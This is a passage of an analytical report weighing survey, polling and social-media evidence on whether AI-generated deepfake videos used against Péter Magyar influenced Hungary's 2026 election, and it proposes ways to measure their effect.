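In the pre-election brief for EDMO, Lakmusz judged that most of the AI content had a "relatively low" potential to deceive, even allowing for differences in how well people recognise AI. In the same month, Demény and colleagues wrote that the survey had confirmed that the videos' "impact was massive in the campaign". The Hungarian edition, published in May, calls the impact only *jelentős* (significant). By July, Political Capital had concluded that AI-generated fearmongering mainly reinforced existing partisan attitudes and did little to expand Fidesz's support.

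These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a video can be easy to recognise and reach millions of people without changing anyone's vote. Lakmusz asked whether viewers would mistake a scene for a recording. The April report used "impact" to mean how many people had noticed AI videos, been unsure about them or been fooled by them. The July study was about political support.

"Massive" was still a poor choice of word, because many readers will have taken it as a claim about votes, and the survey contains no evidence that anyone changed their mind about Magyar.

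Lakmusz's estimate is harder to reconcile with the 37% who had been fooled. The breadth of the question explains some of the difference. The few realistic fakes, not all of which came from politicians, may explain more. After Hungarian authorities stopped a Ukrainian van carrying money and gold in March, the pro-government outlet Ripost made an AI-generated photo that exaggerated the amount of money and showed the arrested bank employees as mafiosi. Lakmusz's journalists, who look at fakes for a living, may also have overestimated other people's ability to recognise them, and nobody tested this by asking a random sample of pensioners whether the telephone video was real.

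### Influence after a warning

A deepfake can influence viewers even when they recognise it as fake. Psychologists have long known that false information can keep shaping people's judgements after a correction. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, published in *Communications Psychology* in 2026, found a similar effect in viewers who had been warned about a deepfake.

The communication researcher Petra Aczél told AFP in the autumn of 2025 that people can believe AI content even when it is labelled and has visible glitches, because they react to it emotionally, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

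If this is right, the attacks could have worked even though Lakmusz found that most of the videos were recognisable. But the experiments do not show that they did, because a video can influence what a viewer thinks after watching it without changing their vote. Hungarians had been forming opinions about Magyar for two years, and they heard his replies as well as the attacks. They would have had much less to weigh against a deepfake of someone they knew nothing about.

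Warnings can also have a downside. Demény and colleagues cite research suggesting that awareness of deepfakes often makes people more sceptical of all video without making them better at detecting fakes. Some of the 52% who had been unsure may therefore have doubted genuine recordings.

### Belief in the war and the puppet stories

Medián also asked about the claims behind many of the videos. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports the answers.

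| Claim | All respondents: false | Fidesz supporters: true | Undecided voters: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, helped by the EU and NATO, is trying to draw Hungary into the war | 62% | 78% | 53% / 23% |
| Foreign governments and international organisations control the Hungarian opposition | 58% | 56% | 46% / 25% |

Fidesz's own supporters were much less convinced by the second claim than by the first, and 22% of them rejected it. The party had built a whole campaign around portraying Magyar as a puppet, including showing von der Leyen in his car and on his phone.

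Fidesz did better on blame for the tension between Hungary and Ukraine. Among undecided voters, 37% mainly blamed the Ukrainian government and 28% the Hungarian one. Political Capital takes this as a sign that the campaign against Ukraine had some effect outside Fidesz's base. This is the survey's best evidence that any part of the message persuaded undecided voters, although real disputes between the two governments could also explain the result.

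These figures show who believed the claims in late March, but not why. Fidesz supporters may have believed them long before anyone generated a video. The July study's conclusion that the videos "reinforced" their views is plausible, but it is an inference from a single survey. To show this, researchers would need to have asked the same people earlier.

The war claim convinced far more voters in 2022, when Fidesz spread it without AI. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, said in an interview with Teczár (2026), *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, that more than half of voters in 2022 believed an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front. In the February 2026 survey by the 21 Research Centre, only 23% thought Tisza would lead the country into the war. The questions were different, so the exact size of the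 drop means little, but the deepfakes did not restore the belief to its 2022 level.

Fear of war also fell. In surveys by the institute Policy Solutions, which Political Capital cited in July, 46% of Hungarians saw an immediate threat of war in 2025 and 29% did in 2026. That is a bad result for a campaign meant to make the danger feel close. The videos may still have had an effect, because fear might have fallen further without them. The question also did not cover which party would make war more likely, so a Fidesz voter could have felt safe because Orbán was still in office.

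Political Capital suggests that the AI campaign may have made Fidesz voters more sceptical. Some doubted even a real incident, the discovery of an explosive device near the Serbian section of the TurkStream gas pipeline a week before the election. In a Medián poll on 7 and 8 April, 59% of Fidesz voters called it a serious threat, but 18% thought it was a politically motivated provocation. Most undecided voters thought it was staged. The poll does not link Fidesz voters' doubts to AI.

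### Reactions on Facebook

Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts between 13 January and 13 March received 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. The figures come from a Political Capital ranking that also covered the two parties' official pages. Krekó told Teczár in May that Magyar's most popular posts had got "at least twice as many" interactions, but on these figures it was 1.7 times as many.

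From 2 to 9 April, Magyar got about 50% more interactions than Orbán from fewer posts (61 against 81), or about twice as many per post. In the last week, politicians close to Fidesz published two and a half times as much as those close to Tisza but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, found that Fidesz politicians posted twice as much as Tisza politicians, who reached two to three times as many people.

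Orbán's figure may even be too high. *Túlfeszített húr* (2026), a report by the Hungarian media research group Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, describes an office in Budapest where more than a hundred people ran fake profiles to boost Fidesz online. The news site 444 had uncovered the office and found traces of paid commenters under Orbán's posts.

The comparison is of little use for judging the AI videos in particular. They rarely appeared on Orbán's page, and NEM's largest audiences came from advertising, which can bring a video millions of views from people who never react to it. Interactions also measure enthusiasm among Facebook users, so they don't count a pensioner who watches a war video without reacting and votes Fidesz. The figures do show that Fidesz could no longer dominate Facebook by publishing more.

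### Why Fidesz failed to persuade

Krekó and Ágnes Urbán, the director of Mérték, gave Teczár different but overlapping explanations, which both their institutes later developed in longer reports. Some of the explanations are better supported than others, and some are hard to reconcile with each other.

Krekó and colleagues argue that Orbán for the first time faced a challenger whom voters trusted more than him and who could contest his claims directly. A Medián survey supports this. In June 2025, before most of the AI videos appeared, 53% of respondents considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, against 44% for Orbán. Fidesz was therefore attacking a rival who already had a better reputation than its own leader. Shortly after the election, about a fifth of Fidesz voters in another Medián survey thought Magyar was suited to lead the government. Some of them may have come round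 to him only because he won, but months of videos portraying him as mad had not prevented that.

**Domestic concerns.** OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, cites a survey in which 69% of Hungarians said living conditions had got worse. Urbán had begun to reassess the power of propaganda before the vote, after hearing a podcast argument that economic data could predict the result. Krekó is wary of economic explanations because he knows of much more evidence that political argument and disinformation can override the economy. The survey gives him some support, since almost all opposition voters said things had got worse while government supporters were much more positive. People's politics clearly affected their view of the economy as well as the other way round. Political Capital's July study also points out that Orbán's government had for years managed to blame Brussels, migrants or George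 Soros for problems at home, so hardship alone does not explain why that stopped working.

In *Túlfeszített húr*, Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely concludes that many more voters were tired of lies and fearmongering than believed Orbán alone could protect them. Krekó thinks government communication lost its "magic" with the 2024 presidential pardon scandal, because Fidesz had built its campaigns on moral panic and the scandal destroyed its moral authority. He also points out that each earlier campaign had a new problem to exploit, such as utility prices, refugees or the outbreak of war, but this one had none. Urbán adds that fear cannot keep rising, and that by 2024 voters could see that Europe had not gone to war.

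Fatigue fits the smaller number of people who believed the war claim, but the explanation can easily become circular if the attack's failure is the only evidence for it. The attack on Tisza's supposed taxes is a partial test because it was new. Mérték reports that the government spent more than 8 billion forints (about €20 million) advertising its consultation on them, that only 1.6 million people answered, and that the government said noticeably little about the result. Voters apparently lacked interest in this subject as well as the war.

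**Dislike of AI** is the best-measured explanation and probably the weakest. Rejection of AI videos was so widespread that it must have included many Fidesz supporters. If they made up 30% of Medián's sample, at least two thirds of them considered such videos entirely unacceptable. Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election* (2025) reports that in an earlier Publicus Institute poll, 81% of respondents, including 69% of Fidesz voters, regarded fake AI campaign videos as election fraud.

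In the Hungarian version of its July study, Political Capital (2026) suggests that disapproval among Fidesz voters partly explains why the AI campaign had only moderate success. Urbán thinks Fidesz started using AI too early and used it too crudely. She says even an unsophisticated voter might suspect that a picture of Manfred Weber leading Magyar on a leash was manipulated. She also says most Facebook commenters objected to such content, even on pro-government media pages.

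Research on warnings suggests that people can disapprove of a technique and still be influenced by it. They can also disapprove without punishing the party responsible. In the Publicus poll, only 26% of undecided voters said that Fidesz was using AI videos misleadingly, compared with 4% who said this of Tisza. Nobody asked Hungarians whether the videos had changed their vote, and the answers would have been unreliable.

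Krekó and colleagues credit independent online outlets that had built large audiences despite government pressure and whose investigations made official messages seem irrelevant. Urbán thinks researchers paid too much attention to people who believed the propaganda and too little to everyone else, especially the young, whom it pushed into political activity. If she is right, the attacks may have helped Magyar. The record turnout is consistent with this, but Tisza also had more than 2,500 semi-autonomous local groups bringing people to the polls, according to *Breaking the Spell*. Máté Varga, who founded the civic campaign group aHang, says in the review that the result is hard to explain in two words, but that his two would be "ground organizing".

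The end of political advertising on Facebook and Google makes it harder to judge whether the attacks worked. Urbán says its importance is hard to overestimate. Political Capital's July study likewise says that evading the ban did not make up for the advertising Fidesz had lost. Yet the same study says that Fidesz's campaign failed because its messages had reached saturation, not because it lacked reach. These claims are in tension, because if nobody new was willing to believe the messages, losing the advertisements did Fidesz little harm. Krekó is more cautious and says it is not certain that more advertising would have worked.

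Fidesz may have continued with a failing campaign because it thought it was winning and so had little reason to check whether its videos worked. According to Mérték, election-night interviews with lesser-known Fidesz figures showed that they had not expected to lose and had trusted their own propaganda and doctored polls more than voters did. Demeny and Krekó similarly argue that Fidesz had become better at spreading its own views than at learning what voters thought.

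Voters' trust in Magyar and their dissatisfaction with conditions in Hungary are the best-supported explanations for why Fidesz was losing, mainly because Magyar's advantage was visible before the AI campaign peaked. These explanations do not establish whether the videos widened or narrowed the final margin, or by how much.

### Why losing does not prove there was no effect

*Breaking the Spell* lists an "AI flop" among the features of the campaign and says that Orbán's AI offensive "failed to persuade". Fidesz's defeat alone cannot establish that, because the same result is possible whether the videos helped Fidesz, hurt it or had no effect. With votes from abroad included, Tisza won the list vote by 14.6 points, 53.2% to 38.6%. If the videos had moved 3% of all voters from Tisza to Fidesz, Tisza would have won by 20.6 points without them, since each switch takes a vote from one party and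 adds one to the other. If the videos had moved 3% of voters from Fidesz to Tisza, Tisza would have won by 8.6 points without them.

It can also be a mistake to treat a party's defeat as proof that a deepfake against it worked. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, an audio deepfake appeared in which the leader of the party Progressive Slovakia seemed to be planning to buy votes. The rival party Smer had led by 0.5 to 1.5 points in the last polls, and it won by 4.9. Demény and colleagues write that the impact was "visible in the results", but ordinary polling errors or late decisions by voters could also explain the difference. In the Hungarian edition, they say only that the recording presumably played a role.

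Their Irish example shows the opposite pattern. In October 2025, a deepfake showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Her support in the polls fell from 44% to 40% within days, but she then won with 63% of first preferences. Her victory does not mean that nobody believed the video.

The Hungarian polls are slightly better evidence. Tisza's lead was 10 to 12 points in January and 9 to 12 in the last week of the campaign. The telephone and execution videos both appeared in between, so they probably did not cause a large net shift. They could still have had small effects, or opposite effects on different groups.

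Researchers could measure the effect only by comparing people who saw the videos with otherwise similar people who did not. Asking voters what they had seen would not be enough, because Tisza supporters were more likely to notice AI videos and already disliked Fidesz. The cleanest method is an experiment in which researchers randomly show some undecided voters the pension deepfake and others a neutral clip, then ask both groups about Magyar straight away and again some weeks later. A third group could see the video with a clear label, to test whether the label helped. The experiment would still not measure the effect of seeing the same accusation dozens of times on Facebook, on television and at bus stops.

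Pest County 5 offers a chance to study real votes, since "Not Our War" aimed most of its advertisements at the constituency's five municipalities. Researchers could compare how Fidesz's share changed there and in similar places nearby:

estimated effect = change in Fidesz's share in the targeted municipalities − average change in similar municipalities

A comparison would need to use municipal results because the constituency boundaries had changed since 2022. The estimate would still be rough, because Bence Tuzson was a government minister, other deceptive advertisements were running in the same area, and five municipalities is a very small sample. No such comparison is publicly known for any of the attacks on Magyar.

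The attacks may also have had effects beyond the vote. Botond Feledy, a foreign policy expert at Partizán, told Lakmusz before the election that people overestimate what Russian disinformation can do on polling day and underestimate how it divides a society over many years. His point applies at least as well to domestic propaganda, which reached far more Hungarians.

### AI fakes since the election

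Parts of the operation shut down quickly. Within days of the election, mass layoffs had begun at the office with the fake profiles. Ten days after the vote, readers could no longer find the "Two-Faced" comic online or in shops, according to Mérték. Global Voices had attributed the comic to Orbán's party, but Mérték names NEM as the publisher and says NEM produced it partly with AI. The comic credits Áron Ambrózy, known from the pro-government site Pesti Srácok, as author and illustrator.

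People from the same circle have not entirely stopped using AI fakes. In September 2026 Szilveszter Szarvas, a former editor-in-chief at Megafon who had openly supported Orbán's government, published a picture of anti-government graffiti on a building in Budapest. Novinky's *Údajné protivládní nápisy na zdi budovy v Budapešti vytvořili pomocí umělé inteligence* reports that the picture was made with AI and the graffiti did not exist. Nothing suggests that Fidesz ordered it.

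Szarvas's picture is less spectacular than the campaign videos but may be harder to recognise as fake, because anti-government graffiti is common and the picture does not attribute invented statements to a politician. It gives a false impression of public anger at Magyar's government, and someone would have to visit the building to disprove it.
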